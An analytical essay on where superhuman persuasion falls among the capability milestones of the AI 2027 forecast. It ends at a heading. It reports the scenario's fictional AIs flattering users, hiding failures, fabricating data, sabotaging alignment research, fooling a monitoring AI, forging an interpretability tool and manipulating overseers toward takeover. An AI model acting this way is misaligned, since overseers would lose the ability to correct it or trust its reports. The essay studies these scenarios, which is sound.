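# Where superhuman persuasion falls in AI 2027's sequence of capability milestones

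## What is AI 2027, and what would count as superhuman persuasion?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story. It describes, month by month, how artificial intelligence might go from the unreliable office assistants of mid-2025 to systems much better than any human at every intellectual task by December 2027. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, so that no real firm is singled out. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, published it on 3 April 2025. Its readers outside the field include Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

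AI 2027 refers to persuasion throughout its story but does not make it one of its four named milestones. To place it among them, we need to know how firmly the authors meant their sequence and what would count as superhuman persuasion.

### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. His reputation as a forecaster rests largely on a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which anticipated models that write out their reasoning before they answer and American export controls on AI chips. Its misses included one relevant to persuasion. Kokotajlo expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing AI 2027*, the new scenario's launch post on Astral Codex Ten.

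Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy group in Washington; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them readable. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls producing the first version in early 2024.

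The AI Futures Project team wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again several times. The foreword also credits feedback from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about the arrival of advanced AI. A game takes 8 to 14 players about four hours and opens in April 2027 of the story, just after OpenBrain has automated coding. The team chose that date because, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, it is the last point in the scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. Everything they wrote about superhuman persuasion comes after that point.

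AI 2027 comes with numerical forecasts for computing power, security, the goals AIs might acquire, the date of automated coding, and the speed of progress after that, but not for persuasion. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast of progress after automated coding informed how far apart the milestones sit. He also said that on the large questions (timing, whether the AIs turn out to have the wrong goals, how far the government gets involved), the team tried to write down what they thought most likely. They filled in the rest to make the story concrete, knowing that any one detail was improbable. He put the chance of the particular goals they gave their AIs at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

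### The plot

OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps the company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than people could alone. China pools its own researchers around DeepCent, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than the best human engineer, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4 follows in September and is better at AI research than any person. It is also misaligned, meaning it has acquired goals its makers did not intend, and it secretly sabotages the research that might expose this. Some of OpenBrain's researchers notice, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the White House forces a joint Oversight Committee on the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

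In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and in a chapter titled "Superhuman Politicking" Agent-5 starts to win over the committee and then the government. A robot economy grows up in 2028, the American and Chinese AIs agree to a sham peace in 2029, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and rebuilds from models that reason in readable English. The new models run from Safer-1 to Safer-4, which is superintelligent by April 2028 and does what its makers want. Safer-4 makes a deal with China's AI, which is misaligned and betrays its own government. By 2030 people are settling the solar system under a world government that Washington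 controls. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible one. Lifland agreed in the interview that humanity gets luckier than it should in the slowdown ending.

### What the dates mean

The title *AI 2027* misled some readers. When the scenario appeared, 2027 was the authors' mode, or single most likely year, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The mode can fall well before the median, the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, because forecasts like these have a long tail of later dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035.

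Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. Alexander explains that they kept the original timeline because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing everything would have been annoying. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team thinks the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than written.

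In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cited a new estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI. On that estimate, the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

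Shifting all the dates equally doesn't affect the order of the milestones, but a change in speed matters because it changes the gaps between them. In the race ending, only nine months separate the superhuman coder of March 2027 from the superintelligence of December, so a "late" ability arrives perhaps half a year after an "early" one. Lifland told AXRP that his median for that interval is two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. If the same sequence were stretched evenly over ten years, an ability that came a month before superintelligence would instead come about a year before it.

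### How a model gets its skills

The AIs in the story descend from the language models behind today's chatbots, which companies build in stages. In pretraining, a neural network predicts the next words in roughly an internet's worth of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. For example, given "Pleased to meet", it learns to produce "you". With enough text, it can also write like almost any author, because that helps it predict the author's next words.

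Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. The company teaches the model to follow instructions, gives it a steady personality and improves particular skills. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This rewards whatever the scorer likes, and people like agreement, so OpenBrain's models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell people what they want to hear.

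### Persuasion, deception and good advice

Persuading people means changing what they believe or decide by communicating with them. Bribes and threats also change decisions, but they work through what people stand to gain or lose. Agent-5 trades favours among senators and considers blackmailing a stubborn official, but these are forms of influence other than persuasion.

Deception means getting someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. It overlaps with persuasion, since lies can persuade, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who uses accurate statistics to persuade a patient to stop smoking deceives nobody. Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data and uses statistical tricks to make weak experiments look better. It doesn't need to be good at arguing to deceive this way, because it relies on readers not having time to check.

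Good advice is harder to separate from persuasion. Suppose a president keeps following an adviser because the adviser keeps being right. The adviser changes the president's mind through knowledge of the world rather than skill at persuasion. A rough test is whether the adviser could have moved the president just as easily towards a worse option. By that test Agent-5 does both, as the AI Futures Project intends. It out-lobbies human lobbyists partly because, being superintelligent, it "can actually give better advice than anyone else, and faster too". It also slants that advice by playing down arguments for actions that would hurt its own interests, and its good record helps get the slanted advice accepted.

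Where superhuman persuasion falls in the sequence depends partly on whether following correct advice counts as being persuaded. If it does, an AI's persuasive power rises more or less automatically as the AI gets smarter, and the greatest power comes last, with superintelligence. If it doesn't, persuasion is a skill with people, which might develop sooner or later than skill at research.

### Four bars for "superhuman"

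The word "superhuman" hides a comparison, and people who argue about superhuman persuasion often have different ones in mind. At least four are in use:

1. The AI persuades better than an ordinary person would.
2. It persuades better than the best individual human persuader.
3. It beats the best human organisations at mass influence.
4. It can convince anyone of anything.

The easiest bar to test is persuading better than an ordinary person, since a researcher can give an AI and volunteers the same task and compare how much each changes an audience's views. This bar is also lower than it sounds, because most people have little practice at changing strangers' minds. An AI could beat them comfortably and still be worse than a competent salesman or lobbyist.

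The natural reading of "superhuman" is better than the best individual human, as in chess. The AI Futures Project applies this standard to Agent-5, which it describes as "much better than the very best" at politics, lobbying and charisma. Unlike chess, however, persuasion has no world championship. The best trial lawyer, fundraiser and party whip may be three different people with skills that do not transfer, so anyone who claims that an AI meets this standard should specify the kind of persuasion.

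Scale matters when an AI's persuasion is compared with that of organisations rather than individuals. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Safer-3 could, in February 2028, easily surpass organisations like the CIA at mass influence campaigns if it had a nation-state's resources. Its campaigns would be cheaper, faster, more effective and harder to trace. Only the third of these advantages is about being more convincing. An AI that was merely decent in each conversation, but could hold ten million at once for very little money, might beat an intelligence agency without matching a great orator. An AI could therefore meet the bar for organisations before it meets the bar for individuals.

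The ability to convince anyone of anything is a different sort of claim, because no human can do it and so there is no human performance to surpass. It may be impossible at any level of intelligence, depending on how far words can influence a human mind. The AI Futures Project discusses the idea in a box headed "Superpersuasion". It answers "Well, maybe!" to whether a machine could persuade someone by text to betray their country, says it is not sure even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, and leaves it out of the plot.

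The date of superhuman persuasion therefore depends on how the term is defined. In one ending of AI 2027, an AI surpasses the best individual persuader by the end of 2027, and in the other, an AI surpasses the best organisations by February 2028. The scenario gives no date for an AI that can convince anyone of anything. Two forecasters who agreed about every future model could still give dates years apart if one compared the models with an average volunteer in an experiment and the other with the best lobbyist in Washington.

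## Which milestones does the scenario name, and why is persuasion not among them?

The four milestones come from a supplement to the story, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long AI would take to go from coding better than anyone to doing everything better than anyone, a period forecasters call "takeoff". It divides this period at the points where AI's contribution to AI research changes most, which is the main reason persuasion has no milestone of its own.

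### The four definitions

A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding in AI research as well as the best coder at the leading AI company, but faster and in many copies. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the top coder. Coding here includes setting up and running experiments, but not deciding which experiments are worth running.

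A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the whole job, including the choice of experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is far better than any human at that job. Kokotajlo and Lifland require its lead over the company's best researcher to be twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one. They measure this on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a gap squares the ratio, so if the best researcher is worth three median ones, an SIAR is worth nine of the best.

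Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to pass a similar test at every cognitive task, including tax law, chess and talking a client out of a lawsuit. In each field, its lead over the best professional must be twice that person's lead over the median professional.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending | Forecast median (80% interval) | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
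| SC | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder, at 30 times the speed and in 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| SAR | All of an AI researcher's work, as well as the best human, at the same speed and scale | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| SIAR | AI research, ahead of the company's best human by twice the gap between its best and its median | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
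| ASI | Every cognitive task, ahead of the best professional by twice the gap between the field's best and its median | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

The multiplier in the last column measures how much AI speeds up progress on algorithms, excluding gains from buying more chips. At a multiplier of 5, the company makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The dates in the forecast column assume that an SC arrives in March 2027 and that the company gets no extra computing power for training. They differ slightly from the dates in the story because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the plot.

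The scenario shows the milestones in a small chart beside the text, where ASI is labeled "Generally superintelligent". The website also grades the AIs' coding against human ability. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a reader complained that the grade for mid-2025 was too generous. One of the AI Futures Project authors replied that it was at the bottom of the professional range, like a coder who makes a living but is below average, and agreed that it might need to come down. These grades help readers picture the AIs of a given month, but the takeoff calculation uses only the four milestones.

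### Turning human years into months

For each gap between two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guessed how long human researchers would need to close it with no AI help and a fixed stock of chips. They then guessed how much the AIs at each end of the gap would speed up the work. Finally, they calculated the calendar time with a simulation in which the speed-up grows exponentially from the lower figure to the higher one.

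For example, in the middle of the sequence, AI 2027 estimates that people alone would need 19 years to get from an SAR to an SIAR, while the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. If the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b as the work gets done, then H years of human work take H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a) calendar years. Here that comes to 0.3 years, or about three and a half months, which is also the median from the simulation.

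The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of cumulative research effort improving the AIs by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that the first AI to match the company's median researcher would have about 10 years of research behind it, and that people would need another 5 to reach an SAR. The total effort therefore grows by half, from 10 years to 15. The gap from an SAR to an SIAR is twice as large on the logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by half twice more, to 22.5 years and then to just under 34, about 19 more than the SAR required.

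AI 2027 gives a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. Otherwise, the company would have to design new training tasks, find the computing power to run them, or solve a scientific problem about how AIs learn. The median estimate is that this would take people four years without AI help. With AI help, the simulated calendar time is about 0.3 years.

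The multipliers are less certain than they look in a table. To get 5 for the SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which cheap, fast coding would save time and computing power, guessed a range for each and multiplied them, which gave 5.8. The same method gave 417 for the SAR, which they thought was too high, so they used two survey-based estimates instead, 26 and 24. The 250 for the SIAR rests largely on the answers of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which about 3.25 came from better judgement about experiments. An SIAR is two such steps above an SAR, and 3.25 squared is roughly 10, so the SAR's 25 becomes 250. For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated by a further factor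 of eight.

I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers, and neither do they.

Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies heavily on intuition and is very uncertain. They had also asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who gave longer estimates of about half a year from SC to SAR and a year from SAR to SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland report no outside estimate for the gap that matters for persuasion, from SIAR to ASI.

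### Everything outside AI research, in one step

Every milestone up to and including the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) concerns AI research. Law, medicine, diplomacy, sales and all other fields come in only with artificial superintelligence (ASI), and Kokotajlo and Lifland covered them all in a few lines.

AI 2027 splits the distance from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) into two parts and measures each against the jump from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an SIAR. The first part comes from a change in the comparison group. An SIAR's lead over the best researcher at one company is twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median. ASI needs a lead of twice the gap between the best and the median in the whole field, which is a wider gap because the field's median is lower. AI 2027 puts this part at a bit less than one jump.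 It puts the second part, extending the AI's ability from AI research to all cognitive tasks, at about half a jump. It rounds the total up to one and a half jumps, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.3 to 7.5.

Because of diminishing returns, one and a half jumps at this stage would take humans working without AI a median estimate of 95 years. But by now the AIs are speeding up research by a factor that climbs from 250 to 2,000, which reduces the time to 0.16 years, or about two months.

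AI 2027 treats the extension to other skills as easy because, once an AI is extremely good at AI research, "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains", especially if its training includes tasks designed to teach general skills. It gives no separate argument for any particular domain, so the calculation would be the same even if skills transferred well to mathematics and badly to reading social situations.

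The human-only time is also very uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, though they can imagine software progress slowing dramatically before ASI if computing power stays fixed. This is why the table's interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect other skills to improve quickly throughout, including before the SIAR arrives. They expect these skills to trail AI research "with varying levels of lag", but don't estimate the lags. They say they focus on AI research because it is the most relevant ability for forecasting takeoff. That is sensible given their method, because each milestone needs a multiplier and, on their account, an AI that became twice as persuasive would not find better algorithms any sooner. They divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying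 them out, which leaves out the time human researchers spend winning over colleagues and funders.

There is a reasonable case for a different order. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss an objection from Erdil and Barnett, who have argued that most of AI's economic value will come from broad deployment rather than research. On this view, automating AI research takes such a wide range of abilities that it might happen only after AI has automated most ordinary work. AIs would then already be doing most of the selling, negotiating and campaigning by the time an SAR arrived. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research needs a wide range of abilities, but they still expect companies to automate it early because they have strong incentives to, data is easy to come by and the work is mostly cognitive. They add that coding has been among the jobs most exposed to automation so far.

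That last point supports an early SC. It gives less support for putting AI research as a whole ahead of everything else, because whether an experiment was well chosen is much harder to score than whether code passes its tests. Persuasion might be easier or harder to learn than research judgement, and the success of coding AIs doesn't show which.

### What the definitions imply for persuasion

Some of the order follows from the definitions. Coding is part of AI research, so an AI that can do all of AI research can also code. An SC therefore can't arrive after an SAR, though both could arrive at the same time if coding were the last skill the AIs mastered. Likewise, an SIAR is by definition also an SAR.

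Persuasion isn't part of coding or AI research, but it is one of the cognitive tasks that artificial superintelligence (ASI) covers. The milestone definitions therefore allow AI to become superhuman at persuasion before the superhuman coder (SC), between any two of the milestones, or at the same time as ASI. They rule out only an ASI that is still worse than the best human persuaders.

"No later than ASI" is a loose limit on when superhuman persuasion arrives. An AI only has to be slightly better than the best human persuader to pass them, but to count as ASI it has to be ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. It could spend years between those two levels. The forecast interval for ASI also runs past 2100, so the limit rules out very few dates.

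A comment by one AI Futures Project author hints that persuasion may come after the SAR. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's committee cuts Agent-4 off from the memory its copies share, and a LessWrong reader asked why an AI that clever would let this happen. The author called it a good objection. He first answered that Agent-4 might have a "spikey" set of abilities, excellent at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get the outcome it wanted. Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any person at this point, so on this answer political skill comes later. But he was defending a plot point, and he offered other explanations too. He also said that anyone who thinks Agent-4 could talk its way out can take this as an objection to the slowdown ending, since the AI succeeds in the race ending.

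### Fifty-four points

The ASI standard also has a technical problem when applied to persuasion. Suppose a researcher scores persuaders by how far they move an audience on a 100-point scale of agreement. The median professional moves people by 2 points and the best by 6, so the best is three times as good as the median. Doubling that gap on a logarithmic scale means multiplying by three twice, so an ASI would have to be nine times as good as the best professional and move the audience by 54 points. These numbers are invented, but any similar ones would show the same problem.

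An audience that starts at 50 on a 100-point scale can move only 50 more points, so no persuader, however intelligent, could meet the standard. Read literally, "every cognitive task" would then mean that ASI never arrives, which is plainly not what Kokotajlo and Lifland meant.

The result depends on the measure. Suppose the median professional moves people by 2 points and the best by 6. On an ordinary scale, doubling that 4-point gap means the AI would need to move people by 14 points, which is a lot but possible. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland spell out the logarithmic reading for the SIAR and describe ASI as roughly the same idea applied to every task. Another option is to score the change in the odds that a listener agrees. If the median professional takes an evenly split audience to 52 per cent agreement and the best takes it to 56, an ASI would take it to about 90. Measures without a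 ceiling, such as money raised, cause no trouble, because it is easy to imagine a fundraiser bringing in nine times as much as the best human.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the logarithmic scale because they think the value of AI researchers' work is spread very unevenly, with a few people producing many times the median value, and they see no sign that the best humans are close to a limit. It is unclear whether persuasion is similar. If the best persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, an AI might pass them but never get far ahead.

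### The milestones since December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the authors' earlier forecast at the end of 2025 and has five milestones instead of four. The first is an automated coder (AC), an AI that can take over all of a company's coding. This is easier to reach than the SC, which requires 30 times as many copies at 30 times the speed. The SAR and SIAR remain, followed by top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The final milestone is still ASI.

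Of the milestones in these forecasts, TED-AI comes closest to being one for persuasion. An AI that matches the top experts at nearly everything should also match the best lobbyists and trial lawyers. TED-AI doesn't require the AI to be far ahead of them, so it avoids the 54-point problem.

The wording has also changed. The old ASI had to excel at "every" cognitive task, while TED-AI and the new ASI have to excel at "virtually all" of them. An AI could now qualify as superintelligent while people remained better at persuasion, as long as persuasion was one of the few exceptions, so the definitions no longer set even a latest date for superhuman persuasion.

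The model also contains nothing specific to persuasion. Its main output is how far AIs can automate and speed up AI research. It starts from METR's measurement of the length of coding tasks AIs can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. It then tracks the AIs' "research taste", their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It derives general abilities from research abilities using a conversion the AI Futures Project describes as very rough. The date for TED-AI therefore depends on when AIs reach a certain level of research skill and on a guess about how their other abilities keep up.

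The dates have moved back and forth. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the SC in December 2031, up to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland thought there was a 30 per cent chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three. Kokotajlo wrote that he still expected "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps taking a year or two longer.

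Then the forecasts moved earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added two ways of predicting the AC, based on how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies and how fast AI revenue is growing. They also described the AC as arriving when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

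By November, Lifland and colleagues described the SAR similarly, as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They now all expect this milestone in 2027. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

A similar test for persuasion would be easy to write, such as whether a political campaign would rather dismiss its speechwriters, canvassers and lobbyists than give up AI. The model has no such milestone, so the closest available estimate is for AI in general. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their estimate for persuasion alone could be higher, because AI might surpass experts at persuasion before it does so at other skills, or lower, if they think persuasion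 is one of the few tasks not covered by "virtually all".

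## When does persuasion appear in the story, and when does it become superhuman?

The milestone definitions fix almost no dates, so persuasion's place in the sequence depends on what the AIs do in the story. The AIs flatter people from the first chapters onwards. AI 2027 first describes an AI as better at persuasion than any human in November 2027 in the race ending (Agent-5) and in February 2028 in the slowdown ending (Safer-3).

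### Flattery and advice before the fork

In late 2025, OpenBrain's researchers find that Agent-1 is often sycophantic. In a few rigged demonstrations, it also hides evidence that it failed a task to get better ratings. The AI Futures Project supposes that training gives models like this a drive towards "self-presentation", or framing their results in the best possible light. None of this meets the lowest of the four bars, persuading better than an ordinary person would. Agreeing with people doesn't change their opinions, although it may improve their opinion of the AI.

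Agent-3, the superhuman coder of March 2027, does the same things more skilfully. It tells white lies to flatter its users and covers up its failures. If a user asks about politics, it agrees with the user's view if it knows it, and otherwise gives the median view of news outlets and educated elites. If OpenBrain's staff ask about the AI race, it answers that there are serious theoretical concerns but current methods seem to be working well so far. That answer is arguably the first persuasion in the story, since it reassures people who might otherwise worry, although most of them already think the same.

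The safety team already builds probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity, and trains them on examples of bad behaviour. One example is an AI trying to persuade humans to give it more power.

From June, OpenBrain increasingly uses Agent-3's advice on how to allocate resources and manage its relationship with the government. People are sceptical at first, but they relax as Agent-3 builds a good record on short-term decisions. Its sycophancy makes it less useful on decisions whose effects are hard to judge. The passage ends with "It's also not yet superhuman." Agent-3 has been superhuman at coding for three months by then, so the sentence must be about its strategic advice. This is the only place where AI 2027 states outright that an AI falls short of the best humans at anything close to persuasion, and even here it describes judgement as much as influence.

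In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3 that is "still better than the typical OpenBrain employee". If that comparison covers the whole job, including persuading colleagues, then AI has passed the ordinary person at persuasion by then. AI 2027 gives no other date for this milestone. Ten per cent of Americans, mostly young people, now consider an AI a close friend, but only 25 per cent approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove.

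### Alarm in Washington

By August, the month the scenario's table gives for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), defence officials are seriously considering dangers that were hypothetical a year earlier. Besides cyberwarfare and the undermining of nuclear deterrence, they ask whether an AI could run propaganda campaigns that "beat intelligence agencies at their own game". Such campaigns would meet the bar for organisations, but at this point they are only a worry. The President, who is used to people sucking up to him and later betraying him, wonders whether the AIs are doing the same.

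Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. Its most important audience is Agent-3, the AI that monitors it, and Agent-4 has "a good sense of exactly how to look good to it". It is much less clear how well Agent-4 could do the same with people.

The October leak establishes that somebody tested Agent-4's persuasion before the fork and that the result was alarming enough for the *New York Times* to report, but not that the persuasion was superhuman. The *Times* story cites evaluations showing "off-the-charts bioweapons capabilities, persuasion abilities" and the ability to automate most white-collar jobs. "Off-the-charts" may describe the persuasion too, or only the bioweapons. *AI 2027* doesn't describe the test, so we don't know whom Agent-4 persuaded, of what, or how well a human did at the same task.

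In a box at the end of the same chapter, the authors say they are now guessing at the strategy of AIs "more capable than the best humans in most domains". If persuasion is one of those domains, Agent-4 could have passed the best human persuaders by October.

Agent-4's behaviour after the fork suggests otherwise. In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its research into how AI minds work. Every copy claims that the techniques are too complicated for humans and gives an indecipherable explanation. The researchers, who are experts in the subject, ask detailed follow-up questions, and the copies contradict one another. In the race ending, Agent-4 makes the same excuse and the alignment team doesn't believe it either, but the company ignores the team's memos, as it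 did earlier ones.

So in both endings Agent-4 fails to win over the people who suspect it. This fits a suggestion by an AI 2027 author, speaking for the AI Futures Project on LessWrong, that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but weaker at corporate politics. Agent-4's failure also means an AI in this story can reach the SAR milestone without being a superhuman persuader.

### Agent-5 at the office

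OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work internally in November 2027. Its 400,000 copies share a memory, and each is so far ahead of the best human at AI research that it roughly qualifies as a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). With the company's Slack messages and emails to learn from, Agent-5 is "better at internal corporate politics than any group of humans", and the AI Futures Project adds that "it's not even close".

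Agent-5 manages what the Oversight Committee sees. It works out what evidence would make the committee halt or sharply slow AI development, and ensures that none appears. It also works out what would increase the committee's trust, and supplies that quickly and in polished form. In an example from a footnote, Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly reads a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but then falsely shows that the model's thoughts are benign, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

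Agent-5 also appeals to the committee's hopes. Its copies produce prototypes and visualisations of what it could do with more autonomy: run power plants better, invent very profitable products, lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf and win the arms race with China. The committee is jubilant and grants it more autonomy.

Much of this is deception, and a forged tool would fool people who can't check it even if the forger argued poorly. Knowing which forgery this committee would accept is closer to a social skill. AI 2027 gives Agent-5 a superhuman ability in this chapter but concedes that its task "isn't a particularly difficult one", because the committee already believes that things are probably fine and that China is only a few months behind.

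Comparing Agent-5 with "any group of humans" sets a stricter standard than comparing it with the best individual persuader. But the comparison covers only politics inside one company, where Agent-5 can read everybody's messages.

In December, OpenBrain gives the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders direct access to Agent-5, which appears on video as a charismatic avatar. AI 2027 describes it as a much more engaging conversation partner than any human, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Within a few months, most senior officials treat it as a trusted adviser, and losing it would feel like both having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend.

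Some people refuse to use Agent-5. Others call them luddites if their reasons are ideological and dinosaurs if their reasons are mundane, while Agent-5 stays gracious to everyone. Agent-5 doesn't have to persuade the refusers, because they lose out to rivals who do use it.

### The "Superpersuasion" box

AI 2027 puts its main discussion of persuasion in a box in the December chapter. It deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligent AI can convince anyone of anything, because such claims invite scepticism. Its only response to the idea that such an AI might talk a typical person into treason is "Well, maybe!"

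The "maybe" carries a footnote about the AI-box experiment, a game devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence. One player plays an AI locked inside a computer, and the other plays its guard, who loses if he concedes that he would have let the AI out. The AI Futures Project says the game is meant for people who are sure no AI could talk them into letting it out, and finds it amazing that any guard ever loses, since all he has to do is not concede. It also mentions a blogger, Tuxedage, who describes several games played without Yudkowsky, some won by the AI player and some lost.

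The games are some evidence that one person can talk another out of a firm commitment using only words. They are weak evidence about treason, because a guard who gives in loses a game, while someone who betrays his country may go to prison. Both players are also human, so the results can't show how much further a superintelligence would get.

AI 2027 depicts ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done very well. Agent-5 has several advantages besides eloquence and good advice. It reacts faster than human lobbyists to new developments and is better at predicting how they will play out. Many important people already believed a plausible story for why people should trust it before it existed, so it mostly has to defend that belief rather than create it. It can produce arguments and evidence for that story, and against rival stories, at superhuman speed. The people it lobbies are also busy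 worrying about the opposition party, the voters, jobs and China.

Near the end of the box, AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as "much better than the very best" at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma, but adds that the plot would make sense without this. This rating is the clearest statement in the race ending that an AI has passed the best individual human, and comes in the December chapter rather than November's.

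The AI 2027 team debated whether to include superpersuasion at all and "ended up weakly predicting it's possible", Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post giving his own opinions. He pictures a scale that runs from an ordinary person to the coolest kid in a group of school friends, then to a really good salesman and then to Steve Jobs. Superpersuasion might be one, two or three steps beyond Jobs, which is still less than the power to convince anyone of anything. He complains that people exaggerate this into godlike hypnosis and then dismiss it.

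Alexander's examples of the best human persuaders include Bill Clinton for charm, Otto von Bismarck for statecraft and Taylor Swift for being loved by millions. He thinks a superintelligence could, at the very least, combine all their skills. He tells readers to imagine it speaking through a video avatar of the most attractive person they have ever seen, not a clunky robot.

The box and the blog post use the same word for different levels of ability. The box stops short of the claim that an AI could convince anyone of anything, and Alexander weakly predicts that an AI could surpass the best individual persuader. These positions are compatible, but "weakly" is much less confident than the scenario's "much better than the very best". The scenario's style requires definite statements, and this one probably sounds more certain than the team was.

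### Winning over the doubters in 2028

By mid-2028, people who warned about AI are mocked because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. Some admit they were wrong. Even those who stay suspicious "often mellow out after long conversations with Agent-5", which AI 2027 describes as "so darn lovable and wise". These people are harder to persuade than the committee because they expect to be manipulated.

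However, AI 2027 says only that this happens "often", and the doubters are also under pressure from other people. A footnote sketches a typical argument. One person objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the evidence for their own safety and that some of its assumptions are subtly flawed. The other replies that nothing bad has happened so far and that the doubter is grasping at straws. Both speakers seem to be human, so by this stage people are arguing on Agent-5's behalf.

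Agent-5 also convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and promises to deliver countermeasures within a few months. The commanders put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Both countries arm themselves in response, so each warning helps make the other true.

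### Persuasion in the slowdown ending

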